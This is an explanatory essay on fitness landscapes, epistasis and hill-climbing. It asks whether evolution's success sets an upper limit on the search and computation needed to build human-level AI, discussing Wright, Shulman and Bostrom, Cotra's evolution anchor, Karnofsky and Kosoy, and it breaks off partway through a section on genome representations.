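# Does evolution's success limit how hard intelligence can be to produce? Hill-climbing and the shape of fitness landscapes

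## What fitness landscapes are and what evolution's success is used to argue

A fitness landscape is a map that assigns a fitness to every possible genotype, with genotypes one mutation apart counted as neighbours. Biologists have used the idea since the 1930s to work out where natural selection can and cannot take a population. It also bears on a argument about artificial intelligence (AI) known as the upper-limit argument. Evolution produced human intelligence by variation and selection, without foresight, and some forecasters conclude that producing intelligence takes no more search than evolution needed. Whether this argument holds depends on the shape of the landscape, that is, on whether small improvements lead all the way from simple nervous systems to complex cognition and on how long the climb takes. It also depends on how lucky the human lineage was.

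A genotype is an organism's genetic make-up or, in most models, just the few positions in it under study. Each position is a locus, and the variants that can occupy it are alleles. Mutation turns one allele into another. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* (Parks, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines fitness as reproductive success, though experimenters often measure growth as a stand-in. Selection is the process by which fitter genotypes leave more descendants and become more common. Drift is change in genotype frequencies by chance alone. It is strongest in small populations, where it can wipe out a helpful mutation before it spreads or carry a mildly harmful one to every member.

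### Wright's landscape

The American geneticist Sewall Wright presented the fitness landscape at the Sixth International Congress of Genetics in Ithaca, New York, in 1932. He had published the mathematics a year earlier, and he used pictures partly for the audience's sake. Pigliucci (2008), in *Sewall Wright’s adaptive landscapes*, recounts that the congress's organiser, Edward East, feared biologists would miss the point without them.

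Geneticists in Wright's time guessed that higher organisms had a thousand genes or more. According to Dietrich and Skipper's *A Shifting Terrain* (2015), Wright put the number of possible gene combinations at around 10^1000, far more than the number of particles in the universe. A species occupies a tiny part of that space, and Wright wanted to know how it reaches the rest. With five loci, the network of genotypes fits on a page. It has 32 genotypes, each one step from five others and two steps from ten. An accurate picture for a whole species would have needed about 9,000 dimensions, but Wright drew a contour map in two, with peaks where fitness is high and valleys where it is low.

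Wright expected the surface to have many peaks. In a February 1931 letter to the geneticist and statistician Ronald Fisher, he called it "very humpy", because mutations that are harmful singly can work well in combination. Wright wrote in 1932 that "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", but higher peaks may lie across valleys, and selection opposes every step down. A population can therefore stay on a low peak indefinitely. Wright proposed that if a species splits into small, partly isolated groups, random drift will move some of them off their peak, and one may land on the slope of a higher peak, climb it and spread by migration. Fisher doubted that populations often get trapped this way. A peak has to be higher than its surroundings in every direction, and he held that stable peaks become scarcer as the number of dimensions grows. He thought a single peak with ridges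 was more likely.

Pigliucci asks why being stuck should count as a problem, since selection weeds out what is not good enough and many lineages only keep up with a changing environment. This is a fair objection for much of biology, but it has less force here. A lineage of clams on a low peak may do very well, but it will not evolve a large brain, and the upper-limit argument depends on some lineage doing so.

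### Three loci, eight genotypes

In the simplest model of movement on a landscape, called hill-climbing or the adaptive walk, a population moves only to a fitter neighbour. The model describes a population under strong selection and rare mutation. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, states the condition as M log M being far smaller than 1/u, where M is the effective population size (roughly, the number of individuals that breed) and u is the mutation rate. A helpful mutation then spreads to the whole population before the next one appears, so the population behaves like a single point on the landscape. The model also requires the landscape to stay fixed, which limits it to fairly short periods because organisms change their own environments over longer ones.

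With two alleles at each of n loci, there are 2^n genotypes, each with n neighbours. Three loci give eight genotypes, which can be drawn as the corners of a cube. The original alleles are labelled a, b and c, and the mutants A, B and C. The fitness values below are illustrative. A hill-climber's path depends mainly on which of two neighbours is fitter.

| Genotype | Additive | Two peaks | Detour |
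|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Abc | 11 | 13 | 9 |
| aBc | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| abC | 13 | 9 | 11 |
| ABc | 13 | 11 | 14 |
| AbC | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| aBC | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| ABC | 16 | 16 | 13 |

In the additive landscape, A adds 1 to fitness, B adds 2 and C adds 3, whatever else is present. The three mutations can arrive in 3! = 6 orders, and every order is an accessible path, meaning a series of single mutations that each raise fitness. A population that starts at abc therefore reaches ABC in three steps and cannot get stuck along the way.

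The two-peak landscape has epistasis, the dependence of a mutation's effect on the other genes present. Adding A to abc raises fitness from 10 to 13, while adding A to aBc lowers it from 12 to 11. A mutation that switches between helpful and harmful shows sign epistasis. If only the size of the effects varied and never their direction, all six paths would stay open. From abc a climber can take A or B, since C alone does harm. If A comes first, the population gets stuck at Abc, a local peak with fitness 13 whose three neighbours are all lower. The best genotype, ABC, is only two mutations away, but both intermediates, ABc at 11 and AbC at 12, are less fit than Abc and form a fitness valley. If B comes first, the population can add C and then A, rising through 12 and 14 to 16. This is the only one of the six orders in which every step raises fitness. Half of the populations that start at abc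 get stuck if each uphill step is equally likely, and all of them get stuck if they always take the steepest step.

The valley exists because B and C are each harmful next to A but helpful once the other is present. Geneticists call this reciprocal sign epistasis. Landscapes like these, where neighbours always differ in fitness, cannot have two peaks without it. According to *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima* (2026), a landscape with K peaks must contain at least K − 1 instances of it.

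The converse is false, as the detour landscape shows. In that landscape, A alone lowers fitness from 10 to 9 and B alone lowers it to 8, but together they raise it to 14, so a valley lies between abc and ABc. The landscape still has only one peak. A population at abc can gain C, then A, then B, and then lose C, with its fitness rising at every step from 10 to 14. Kaznatcheev uses a similar cube to show that a third locus can provide a path around a valley.

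Three loci are about as many as anyone can check by hand. *Higher order epistasis and fitness peaks* (2017) counts 1,862 possible patterns of uphill and downhill steps on the three-locus cube, and 193,270,310 for four loci. Examples this small are useful for defining the terms, but they don't show what the landscape for brains looks like.

### Two arguments from evolution to AI

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued as early as 1976 that evolved intelligence should give engineers confidence, much as birds and bats had demonstrated flight before anyone built an aeroplane. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a compact version in 2010. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, took this reasoning apart and distinguished two arguments in it. The argument from problem difficulty leaves the engineers' method open:

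1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is non-hard for them, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably manage it before too long.

The conclusion is that engineers will build human-level AI before long. Shulman and Bostrom treat the first premise as established and grant the fourth. They point out that the third needs support from outside evolution, namely some reason to think that engineers are good at finding new tricks. This premise is awkward to defend, because if engineers are so good that they can solve problems that would defeat blind search, the argument doesn't need evolution's example.

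These premises rest on the claim that, among all possible algorithms, one that yields human-level intelligence on practicable hardware is not too hard to find. Shulman and Bostrom remark, in a parenthesis, that this depends on unknowns such as how far the shape of the fitness landscape "favors hill-climbing". If the landscape for intelligence resembles the additive cube, any climber succeeds, and one success is a fair sample of what search can do. But climbers can get stuck if it resembles the two-peak cube, and one success doesn't show how many others did.

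The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps the first two premises and replaces the rest. Its third premise is that computers will soon be fast enough for genetic algorithms (programs that mutate and select candidate solutions) to carry out, on a human timescale, as much cumulative selection as occurred in human ancestry. Such programs should then match some of evolution's results, including human-level intelligence. This version requires hardware and a workable test of fitness but no insight into how minds work.

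Shulman and Bostrom judged the hardware for a straightforward re-run of evolution to be far out of reach, but engineers would not have to repeat everything. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to evolve the chemistry of cellular energy again. Natural selection also acted on immune systems and many other traits besides brains, and it favoured intelligence only where the benefits outweighed the extra energy and slower maturation it required. An engineer can select for intelligence directly and set tests of gradually rising difficulty, which can make the fitness landscape easier to climb than the one on which human ancestors evolved. Shulman and Bostrom could not estimate how much computation this would save.

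Both arguments need the second premise, and Shulman and Bostrom test it against two scenarios. In the first, Non-hard Intelligence, many simple algorithms for intelligence exist and are easy to discover, so a smooth path of small improvements runs from the most primitive nervous systems to human-level brains. Most planets with life therefore produce human-level intelligence. In the second, Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them. Evolution needs extraordinary luck to find one, and only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level intelligence.

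We can't tell these scenarios apart just from the fact that humans evolved, because observers always find that their own evolution succeeded, however improbable it was. This is called an observation selection effect. How far other evidence can make up for it depends partly on which of two disputed rules we use to reason about our own existence, the self-sampling assumption or the self-indication assumption.

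### Three meanings of difficulty

"Difficulty" has three different meanings in these arguments. In the second premise, it means the chance of success per planet. In the remark about hill-climbing, it means something closer to the number of search steps, including variants that fail as well as those that spread. In the argument from evolutionary algorithms, it means the computation needed to repeat the search.

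In the two-peak cube, a climb from abc has a one-half chance of success if all uphill steps are equally likely, and a successful climb takes three steps. Someone reproducing it on a computer would need two runs on average, and each run would use computation for every variant tested. As a rough formula, the expected computation is (1/p) × N × c, where p is the chance that a run succeeds, N is the number of variants tested per run and c is the computation needed to test one. Population sizes and generation times help estimate N for Earth, and the computation needed to simulate a nervous system helps estimate c. Earth's history is a much poorer guide to p, because it is a single run and no one could have observed it if it had failed. Shulman and Bostrom note that if the second premise is false, a faithful re-run would have to simulate vast numbers of planets, which would increase the computation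 accordingly.

These quantities can vary independently. Suppose that life needed one very unlikely mutation early on and could then improve by small steps. Then p is tiny, but an engineer who can supply that mutation by hand faces an easy search. Or suppose that an uphill path is open to every lineage on every planet but takes an enormous number of steps. Given enough time, p is close to one, but the search would still take an impractical amount of computation. The computation needed per test depends on other factors. Evolution tested organisms in a physical world that already existed, whereas a programmer has to simulate the brain and perhaps its surroundings as well.

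So the third premise of the argument from problem difficulty moves from a claim about how often planets produce intelligence ("non-hard" for evolution) to a claim about search and cost ("not extremely difficult" for engineers). The two scenarios also link the shape of the landscape to how often intelligence evolves, though the two can vary separately. Intelligence might still evolve on most planets in a landscape full of valleys, if populations had reliable ways of crossing them.

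### Stopped, or still climbing

A hill-climber can fail by getting stuck on a peak that is not the highest. Wright worried about this, and it happens to the population at Abc in the two-peak cube. Most work on the subject has dealt with this kind of failure.

The other way is to make the climb too long. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, treat this as a separate and less studied question, since it can arise on a landscape with a single peak and nowhere to get stuck. Kaznatcheev observes that Wright simply assumed a population away from a peak would reach one in a reasonable time. The assumption is safe on a landscape without sign epistasis, because no climb over n loci takes more than n steps. It is less safe on the detour cube, where ABc differs from abc at two loci but the only uphill route between them takes four steps, because the population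 has to gain C and later lose it. *Simple sign epistasis and evolutionary detours in fitness landscapes* (2026) connects such reversals with simple sign epistasis, in which only one of the two interacting mutations switches between helpful and harmful. Two extra steps matter little, but theorists have constructed landscapes with many more loci on which a climber would not finish in any feasible time. Nobody knows whether living things face landscapes like that.

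The two failures weaken different parts of the evolutionary arguments. Valleys lower the chance of success on each planet, unless populations can cross them. A long climb takes more search steps, and it also lowers the chance of success if it outlasts the planet's habitable period. Neither of Shulman and Bostrom's scenarios quite describes a path that goes uphill all the way but that evolution has time to finish on only a few planets. On Earth, evolution finished the climb in roughly four billion years, which sets an upper limit on the length of the only climb anyone has observed.

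## The case that evolution's success sets an upper limit on the difficulty

Evolution took four billion years to produce human intelligence, but engineers don't work at the pace of animal generations. Forecasters who hold the upper-limit argument want a limit they can compare with a computer's output, so they consider how much searching natural selection did and how well it searched. They argue that it searched for a very long time, but badly. If so poor a method found human intelligence, they reason, then intelligence can't be very hard to find, and a better method should find it with less searching.

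Moravec and Chalmers argued, in Shulman and Bostrom's summary, that human engineering is already vastly better than evolution in some areas and will probably overtake it in the rest. In their version of Chalmers's argument, evolution produced human intelligence "mechanically and non-miraculously", so another mechanical process should be able to produce it too. This establishes that engineering intelligence is possible but gives little indication of how much time and computation it would take. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, addressed that question in 2008. He conceded that evolution's full computing resources were far out of reach, but he expected people to repeat its progress in much less time and with much less computation, partly because nervous systems are less than a billion years old and the earlier history may not matter.

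*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimates this upper limit. TAI is transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report uses six biological anchors, or reference points, for the computation that training such a system might take. The largest is the evolution anchor, an estimate of the computation done by all animal nervous systems from the first neurons to modern humans. It describes a pessimistic case in which human ingenuity saves almost no computation compared with simulating natural selection from a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells.

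Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, gave the most persuasive version of the argument in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He argued that even if human brains reason in ways no present-day AI method can match, re-running the whole history of natural selection should rediscover whatever makes them unique. This argument doesn't require a theory of intelligence, because engineers who can think of nothing better can copy evolution. Producing intelligence should therefore be no harder for them than copying evolution. This limit holds only if the copy can be relied on to work.

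### Why selection looks like a weak searcher

Shulman and Bostrom list ways in which natural selection is inefficient as a method for producing intelligence. Some of the inefficiency comes from the traits it favors. The burdens of having a brain, the demands of other traits, and early death all weaken selection for intelligence. In a very dangerous environment, an animal has little time to benefit from what it learns, so intelligence is less useful. When selection for intelligence is weak, each improvement spreads more slowly, which delays any later improvement that depends on it.

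More waste comes from how new variants arise. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have reliably killed their carriers. If an embryo can't develop without a certain gene, mutation will still go on breaking that gene, and those offspring will die. A programmer would protect the gene after the first few failures. Evolution also doesn't use the effects of past mutations to predict the effects of similar ones. If nine mutations that thin the insulation around nerve fibres have all made animals slower to react, a tenth is still as likely to occur as before, while an engineer would have noticed the pattern and tried something else. An engineer could also notice that a search had stalled on a local peak and make it explore more widely.

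Cotra adds two more reasons to think evolution's search was inefficient. The number of animals alive depends on how many a habitat can feed, not on how many the search needed, so populations were probably far larger than necessary. Reproductive success in the wild is also a noisy signal of intelligence, because many clever animals die by accident and many dull ones breed. Tests designed for the purpose could measure the desired behaviour with much less noise.

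Shulman and Bostrom write that avoiding such waste could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) "for aught we know". But not everything on the list is pure waste. In Wright's theory, chance moves small populations off low peaks, and a search without noise might lose that way out. Even without a precise figure, we can see that a method is poor if it repeats its fatal mistakes indefinitely.

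### Creatures tried and genomes possible

The computer scientist Eric Baum estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived on Earth, and argued that this is too few for evolution to have found its designs by brute force. The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 base pairs, each of which can be any of four letters, so there are 4^(3 × 10^9), or about 10^1,800,000,000, possible sequences of that length. If each creature counts as one trial, 10^40 creatures could test every possible sequence of 66 letters, which is much shorter than a typical gene.

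Counting every possible genome exaggerates the problem, since much of the sequence isn't under selection and a vast number of different genomes would produce an intelligent animal. The fraction that would do so matters far more than the total number of possible genomes, but nobody knows what it is. Unless that fraction is enormous, evolution needed a fitness landscape in which each useful genome lay close to another that was already good enough to survive. Supporters of the upper-limit argument find this encouraging, because a search that makes few trials and can't plan ahead succeeds only where small steps lead to improvements. Shulman and Bostrom point out that Baum's count leaves out any other planets where the same search may have failed.

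### How fast selection gathers information

Another way to measure evolution as a searcher is by how much information selection can gain in a generation. This is measured in bits, where one bit is the information gained by ruling out half the possibilities. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) traces the idea to the geneticists J. B. S. Haldane and Motoo Kimura. Haldane showed that fixing an allele (spreading it to every member of a population) takes the same number of selective deaths whether selection is weak or strong. Kimura then showed that this number equals the information gained by fixing the allele.

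A simple case explains the familiar limit of one bit per generation. Suppose a population without sex doubles each generation and then loses half its members. Even if only the less fit die, the best variant can at most double its share each generation. A variant carried by one individual in 1,024 therefore needs ten generations to take over, and since 1,024 is 2^10, the population gains ten bits in that time. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, gives the general limit as log₂(N/2) bits per generation, where N is the number of offspring per pair. Four offspring allow one bit and sixteen allow three. Worden derived this limit in 1995 and believes it holds with or without sex.

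The physicist David MacKay disagreed. In his 1999 model, a genome has G bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The fitter half of the offspring survive to breed. With mutation alone, the population gains up to about one bit per generation, as Kimura would have expected. With sex, it gains on the order of √G bits per generation.

A genome of G = 10,000 bits shows why. If the bits start at random, individuals average 5,000 good ones, with a standard deviation of √G/2, or 50. Removing the worse half of the population raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 bits. If the survivors reproduce by cloning, repeated culls soon leave only copies of the few best genomes, with little variation left to select from. Sex reshuffles the survivors' genomes, so the next generation again varies by on the order of √G bits, and the next cull raises the average by a similar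 amount. Sex can also bring together, in one descendant, good bits that arose in different individuals.

Worden calls the additive assumption absurd. How a protein folds is not a sum over its letters, and a metabolic cycle fails if any of its reactions fails. Fitness is then at least a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. This objection is weaker than Worden thinks, because only an individual's rank matters in MacKay's model, and a product of equal positive factors ranks individuals exactly as a sum does. The additive assumption becomes a problem when a part is useless or harmful until another part is present, which is the kind of epistasis that closed off paths in the three-locus cubes. MacKay's fast rate therefore applies to the smoothest landscapes, which are easy to climb anyway.

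Worden's own example depends on the same point. He imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%. Only about one random individual in 10^12 would have all 40 bits right, so the organ has to evolve in stages, say ten stages of 4 bits that each raise fitness by 2%. One individual in 16 has the first 4 bits by chance, and with a 2% advantage that group needs about 130 generations to reach half the population. Ten such stages take 1,300 generations, or 0.03 bits per generation. Worden can think of no way for sex to speed up the spread. But if each stage is useful on its own, recombination lets all ten spread at once, and the total falls towards 130 generations. If each stage is useless without the one before, they have to spread in order, and the total stays at Worden's 1,300.

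Simulation supports MacKay, at least on smooth landscapes. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a blog post, argued for a strict limit, but its addendum describes a program that failed to reproduce that limit. The program gave each pair four children, shuffled their genes at random and kept the top half. The computer scientist Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount of genetic information a population could support scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate.

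The most general result so far comes from Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They define information as the difference selection makes to where evolution ends up. Let φ(u) be the probability of an outcome u under mutation and drift alone, and ψ(u) its probability with selection as well. The information, in bits, is

D = Σ ψ(u) log₂[ψ(u)/φ(u)].

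If selection fixes the letters at n sites in a genome and leaves the rest random, D comes to 2n bits, because each site has four possible letters. Hledík and colleagues prove that D, measured over the make-up of the whole population, can't grow in a generation by more than

k × N × C.

Here N is the population size. k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on the choice of both parents. C is the cost of selection, a measure of how much fitness varies between individuals. If the better half of a population leaves all the offspring, C is exactly one bit. For 10,000 sexually reproducing animals, the limit would then be 20,000 bits per generation.

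Actual gains come close to this limit only when selection on each gene is weak. If selection is so strong that a single carrier of an allele leaves all the offspring, the allele is fixed in one generation. But the gain falls to one bit per unit of the cost of selection, because most of the selection speeds up the allele's spread and only a little makes that spread more certain. Hledík and colleagues say this is why Kimura and Worden, whose models left out chance, found much stricter limits. In one of their simulations, 40 individuals with 1,000 loci under weak selection maintained 88 bits at a cost of only 0.0012 bits per generation. Each locus barely departed from chance, but the trait they jointly controlled shifted a long way. These loci again had equal effects that never changed direction.

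Selection in a large sexual population on a smooth landscape can gather information thousands of times faster than the one-bit rule allows. The rule is a better guide to clones, and perhaps to traits whose parts have to appear in a fixed order. Researchers also disagree about what to count. Worden counts information in visible traits, MacKay counts good letters in the genome, and Peck (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, proposes a measure based on what organisms reveal about their environments.

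### What the limits allow for brains

Worden applies the strict limit to the history of nervous systems. Trilobites had eyes with thousands of receptors 540 million years ago, which would have been useless without a brain to process their input. Animals have gone through an estimated 100 million generations since then. Worden assumes, only as an illustration, that a tenth of the design information evolution adds goes to the brain. At one bit per generation for the whole body, the design of any animal brain then contains at most about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

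On MacKay's assumptions, time is hardly a constraint. A genome of 10^8 bits would gain up to 10^4 bits per generation and be full after about 10,000 generations. The limit is then the genome's capacity, which for humans is 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes, though Hledík and colleagues think the true content is probably far lower. The two approaches give limits that differ by a factor of 600, but on either one the inherited design of a brain would fit on two compact discs.

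The part of the design that is special to humans looks even smaller on Worden's assumptions. Human brains have been expanding rapidly for about two million years. Worden counts that as 10,000 generations, which implies 200 years per generation; at 20 years each, it is 100,000. Even if the brain gained a full bit every generation, the total would be 100,000 bits, or 1% of the 10 million. Worden concludes that human brains are mostly a larger version of a primate design, with very little new design. If so, the final step to human intelligence added little compared with what came before, which fits the upper-limit argument.

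A short design isn't always easy to find, though. A random 40-character password contains only a few hundred bits, but it can't feasibly be guessed. Selection could assemble millions of bits because the environment gave feedback on a few at a time. The information limits describe how fast such feedback can accumulate, but they don't show that it was available at every step. In Shulman and Bostrom's Hard Intelligence scenario, only one planet in 10^1000 produces intelligent life, which would leave the rest of the visible universe without any. Luck on that scale amounts to about 3,300 bits, since 10^1000 is roughly 2^3,300. That is about 0.03% of Worden's 10 million bits, so it would barely change the total.

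### From neurons to FLOP

To compare evolution with a computer, forecasters have to convert its search into floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps engineers use to measure computation. The world holds 4–6 × 10^30 bacteria and similar microbes but only about 10^19 insects. Shulman and Bostrom nevertheless count neurons, because testing a variant in an evolutionary algorithm usually takes more computation than producing it, and testing for intelligence probably means simulating a brain as it develops and learns.

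Insects dominate the neuron count. A fruit fly has about 10^5 neurons, an ant 250,000 and a honeybee just under a million, though most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. If all 10^19 insects had a fruit fly's brain, a deliberately generous assumption, they would have 10^24 neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to cover birds, mammals, reptiles and small crustaceans, giving 10^25. Humans add very little, because before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

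The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP per second. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million. Models that divide the cell into many compartments take three or four orders of magnitude more than Hodgkin–Huxley, and abstract models of whole groups of neurons take two or three orders of magnitude less than the simple model. The range is therefore about 1 to about 10^10 FLOP per second per neuron.

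Shulman and Bostrom then suppose that a computer has to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, so it must run a billion times faster than life did. The speed it needs is

10^25 neurons × 10^9 × (FLOP per second per neuron).

This comes to between 10^34 and about 10^44 FLOP per second. The upper figure matches theirs, but they print 10^31 for the lower one, a thousand times less. To reach 10^31, simulating a neuron would have to take a thousandth of a FLOP per second, and nothing in their inputs supports that. Perhaps someone applied the reduction for abstract models twice.

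The slip affects one of their conclusions. Shulman and Bostrom say that even a century of Moore's law, the long-running growth in computing power, would not close the gap. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOP per second, and ordinary computers had been gaining an order of magnitude every 6.7 years. A century at that pace adds about 15 orders of magnitude and reaches 10^31, enough to meet their printed low end. With the corrected figure of 10^34, the computer still falls short by a factor of a thousand, which agrees with their conclusion.

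Cotra counts differently. Almost all animals have neurons, so she dates the first nervous systems to the origin of animals about 6 × 10^8 years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. For the animals alive at any moment she relies on nematodes, tiny worms that number between 10^20 and 10^22. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons, and Cotra assumes that each worm performs about 10^4 FLOP per second. Taking 10^21 worms gives

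10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP.

As a check, Cotra estimates the computation done by today's human population. Seven billion people, each at 10^15 FLOP per second, total 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, close to the worms' 10^25. But there were far fewer people for most of history, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same, so she takes the worm as the average ancestor.

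Shulman and Bostrom give computing speeds for a run lasting a year, while Cotra gives a total amount of computation. Multiplying the speeds by the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10^7, makes the estimates comparable.

| Estimate | What it counts | FLOP per second for each | Speed for a one-year run (FLOP per second) | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, abstract models | 10^25 neurons | 1 | 10^34 | 3 × 10^41 |
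| Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons | 10^25 neurons | 10^3 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, Hodgkin–Huxley | 10^25 neurons | 1.2 × 10^6 | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, many compartments | 10^25 neurons | about 10^10 | 10^44 | 4 × 10^51 |
| Cotra | 10^21 worm-sized animals | 10^4 | 3 × 10^33 | 10^41 |

Cotra's figure is almost the same as the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range. Without the correction, their lowest total would be 3 × 10^38, well below hers. The agreement is partly luck, because one estimate counts flies' neurons and the other counts whole worms. Shulman and Bostrom's range extends about ten orders of magnitude above its low end, almost entirely because of uncertainty about how much of a neuron's behaviour a simulation has to reproduce. Quoting 10^41 as the amount of computation evolution did therefore assumes that very little of that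 behaviour matters.

### Using the figure as a bound

Cotra's figure of 10^41 is the median of a distribution with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a longer tail on the low side. She thought there was a case for moving the whole distribution lower, since engineers could improve on evolution in fairly straightforward ways. She left it where it was, partly to allow for computation she had not counted, such as simulating the forerunners of true neurons or early animals' DNA.

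Cotra gave the evolution anchor 10%, her probability that the computation needed falls around that level rather than around one of the lower anchors, which together received 80%. She therefore thought it about 90% likely that the methods of 2020 could produce transformative AI with evolution's computation or less, given suitable data and training environments. The remaining 10% was for the possibility that it would take more, and she could see someone defending 25% for this but not 50%.

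Karnofsky argues in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that such an estimate can show by when the absence of transformative AI would be surprising, even if it is wrong about how that AI will be built. He agrees with most criticisms of Cotra's method, including that it treats computing power as the only serious obstacle and that it assumes one gigantic run of trial and error, which is almost certainly not how anyone will build transformative AI. Cotra projected that by 2100 it would be affordable to do as many computations as all animals in history. Karnofsky says he would be "significantly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by then, and he puts the chance of its arriving by then at about two in three. He calls the evolution analysis very conservative, because machine learning makes progress much faster than natural selection does.

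Even so, Karnofsky went no higher than two in three, because a limit on computation covers only one of the things a project needs. He allowed that giving an AI enough attempts at the hardest tasks might prove prohibitively difficult. Others accept the reasoning but dispute the estimate of how much computation evolution used. Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, thinks it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, call it a "soft upper bound" and collect proposed corrections, some of which would raise it and others lower it. Cotra's main forecast, centred on the 2050s, no longer seems plausible, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), because most current forecasts are earlier, but a forecast that was too late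 does not refute an upper limit.

Cotra also considered how her lower anchors might all be underestimates. One possibility was that every workable design is surrounded by astronomically many bad local minima, the equivalent of low peaks on a fitness landscape, and any search method researchers try gets stuck in one of them. She saw no strong reason to expect this, because simple training methods had already produced a wide range of useful behaviour.

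## Three objections to the upper limit

Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is an estimate of the computation in a single search that is known to have succeeded. Using it as an upper limit on the computation needed to produce AI means assuming that a similar search would probably succeed again, that engineers could set one up, and that the computation it would take is relevant to what engineers will do. Critics have attacked all three assumptions.

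### The search may have been lucky

The expected computation is roughly (1/p) × N × c, where p is the chance that a run succeeds. The evolution anchor estimates only N × c, so treating it as an upper limit assumes that p is close to one. If only one run in a million succeeds, the expected computation rises from 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP. In Shulman and Bostrom's Hard Intelligence scenario, it rises by a factor of 10^1000, which is more than any computer could ever perform.

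One completed search is weak evidence about how long such searches usually take. Suppose a search has the same small chance of success every year, and a finished one, picked at random, took t years. At 95% confidence, the average length could be from about a quarter of t to forty times t. Forecasters could tolerate an error of that size, but Earth wasn't picked at random. We could only have evolved where the search succeeded, and because of this observation selection effect, the true average could be longer by any amount.

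In an online post, *Computation complexity of AGI design*, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy described how such luck might have worked. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with a human breadth of ability. Kosoy treats designing an AGI as an optimisation problem in which the designer has to find a program that scores highly on some measure of general problem-solving ability. Kosoy conjectures that the work this takes grows exponentially with the length of the program. The support for this is mostly an analogy with the NP-complete problems, a large family of hard problems linked so that a fast method for any one of them would solve them all. A general intelligence seems too good to be true in a similar way, because its owner could give it every other problem.

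If the design problem is that hard, evolution shouldn't have solved it. Kosoy answers that in an infinite universe even an extremely unlikely success happens somewhere, and observers exist to ask about it only where it does. The timing is then puzzling, because lucky steps should be spread roughly evenly over the period in which a planet is habitable, whereas human intelligence seems to have appeared quickly, after human ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

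To resolve the puzzle, Kosoy divides intelligence into an easy module, E, and a hard module, H. Ordinary selection can improve E gradually but has no practical way to find H, which contains most of the complexity. For a long time, an early version of E works with h, a crude substitute that does H's job in a narrow range of cases. Then H appears "out of the blue" in a chimpanzee-like ancestor and replaces h. Improvements to E now increase fitness a great deal, so selection improves it quickly, producing modern humans. On the fitness landscape, the lineage climbs to a local peak, jumps a very wide valley by luck and climbs again. The jump is nearly all of the difficulty, even though nearly all the visible progress happens during the climbs.

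The model would be doubtful if H had appeared just after something H depended on, because a miracle shouldn't happen as soon as it becomes possible. Kosoy's best candidate for such a precondition is hands, which the post dates to about 100 million years ago, and it estimates that trees will disappear in another 600 million years. If H was equally likely to appear at any time in those 700 million years, it had about a one-in-seven chance of appearing in the first 100 million, which is mildly surprising at most.

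If Kosoy is right, engineers who repeated evolution's search would end up with something like h. They would have to copy H from the human brain, and could then improve E or write a new one.

Readers of the post replied that dolphins, octopuses and some birds are also fairly intelligent. These animals are not human ancestors, so humans could have evolved and asked the question even if none of them had become intelligent. Their intelligence is therefore some evidence that natural selection can reach that level without extraordinary luck. Any lucky step would then have to lie above the level these lineages reached, but this doesn't limit how improbable that step was.

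Another reader thought the harder part was getting from worms to chimpanzees. Programs of the time could play chess and schedule a company's deliveries, which no chimpanzee can do, but they couldn't move through a jungle or reliably tell cats from dogs. This evidence is out of date, since computers can now easily tell cats from dogs.

Kosoy conceded in the discussion that exponential difficulty might still leave human-level intelligence within practical reach, and was surer that a hard step existed than that it came after the chimpanzees. A later note calls the post's treatment of observer selection "unforgivably oversimplified". The model is still useful because it shows that steady improvement before and after a lucky step doesn't rule the step out.

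### The search may have had a favourable space

Baum, who argued that too few creatures have lived for evolution to have worked by brute force, also held that the genome's organisation is a valuable representation. A representation is a way of encoding designs that determines which ones are a single change apart. Suppose an animal would run faster with slightly longer front legs. If each leg has its own gene for length, the animal needs two mutations, and either one alone leaves it with a limp. If one gene sets the length of both legs, a single mutation is enough. The possible bodies and their fitnesses are the same in both cases, but the shared gene lets evolution reach the faster body without crossing a fitness valley. How far real genomes work like this is a question about development.

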